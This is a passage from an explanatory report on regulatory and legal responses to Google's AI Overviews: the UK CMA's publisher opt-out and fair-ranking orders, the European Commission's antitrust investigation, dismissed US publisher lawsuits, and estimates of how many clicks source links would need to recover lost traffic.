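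In January, the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) set out a plan to wait 12 months to see how the CMA's first measures worked before deciding whether to act on payment. After Google announced in May that it would build more AI into Search, the CMA said it would bring that work forward if needed.

The CMA will track how many publishers use the controls. A low number would be hard to interpret, since publishers might stay in AI answers because they are satisfied or because they are afraid to leave. Deals in which Google pays for content would be better evidence that the right to refuse has given publishers bargaining power.

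A second order, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), makes Google rank results by objective criteria that don't discriminate, including inside AI features. That should protect publishers from unfair treatment, but it doesn't limit how often an AI answer appears above their links.

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a competition case against Google in December 2025. It is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and video creators, or gives itself access to content that rival AI developers can't get, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025). Fortune's *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems* (2025) reports that regulators were concerned that AI Overviews and AI Mode used content without paying for it or offering a way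 to opt out.

Google's new opt-out switch addresses part of that concern, so in July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire on whether it is useful, with replies due by 28 August. The Commission asked whether they would opt out, what would influence that decision, and what they thought of Google's plan to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the answers could determine the outcome of the case, which could end in a fine.

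*Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two bad options for publishers. Those that stay in let Google summarise their reporting, and those that opt out lose visibility in the part of the page that people see first. The two-site example suggests that most publishers will stay in. If the Commission accepts the opt-out as a full solution, publishers in Europe will have gained control over their content but probably few visits and no guaranteed income.

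The Commission's concern about privileged access could lead to a different remedy. If Google could no longer use its position in search to get content for AI, it would have to negotiate for that content as OpenAI does. Publishers large enough to get a contract might then be paid, though the Overviews would remain.

### Publisher lawsuits in the United States

American publishers have so far lost their competition cases against Google. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the first on 20 March 2026, in which two newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle in Arkansas and Emmerich Newspapers in Mississippi, accused Google of abusing its power in search. Mehta ruled that they had sued too late and that they lacked standing because they hadn't shown that they took part in the market they said Google had restrained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers’ ‘Monopoly Broth’ Antitrust Claims*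 (2026).

The newspapers had also accused Google of tying by making a place in search conditional on supplying content for AI. Tying normally means selling one product only to customers who also take another. Mehta said the newspapers were instead describing a sale in which the customer has to supply a product in return, Press Gazette reports. A tying claim also requires two separate products, and Google argued successfully that Search and AI Overviews are not separate.

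On 30 September, Mehta dismissed similar suits by Chegg, an education technology company, and Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety. He wrote that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", as quoted by Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*. Rao (2026) explains in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that the companies had relied on an "expectation" about how Google would treat them, when they needed an agreement. According to 久遠 (2026) in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, they also defined the market too vaguely and failed to show that Google was tying separate products. Mehta did not rule on their state-law claims.

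Mehta ruled that the harm these publishers described did not fit the competition claims they had brought, so they could not enforce in court the exchange of content for visits that had supported the web for two decades. He did not find that Overviews leave their traffic unharmed.

The same conduct can lead to different results in different countries. An American tying claim fails if Search and AI Overviews are one product, as Google argues. The UK's CMA didn't have to prove that they were separate products, because strategic market status allows it to regulate how Google uses content within a single service.

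In copyright cases, American courts deciding whether a use is fair consider how far it replaces the original and harms its market, so Agarwal and Sen think their experiment may be relevant. But the experiment doesn't establish that the Overview's wording is substantially similar to any article, or that Google's use of the article is unfair. A publisher would still have to prove its case about particular works, which would be difficult if the summary repeated only facts, since copyright doesn't protect them.

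### Changing the results page

None of these remedies directly changes the AI Overview's position above the links, although nearly all of the lost clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment came from searches where it was at the top. Agarwal and Sen suggest making source links much more prominent and testing page designs that lead more people to the original articles.

The CMA's order goes a small way towards this by requiring clear attribution and a clear way to reach the source. Google has also made the links in its AI features more prominent, according to Abu-Fadel.

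But better links would have to bring in far more visits than they do now. If 8% of the 0.38 organic clicks per search in the experiment were on links inside the Overview, those links received about 0.03 clicks per search. With all other clicks unchanged, they would need about 0.26, nearly nine times as many, for websites as a group to recover their lost clicks. Even then, many of the visits would go to websites other than the ones that lost them.
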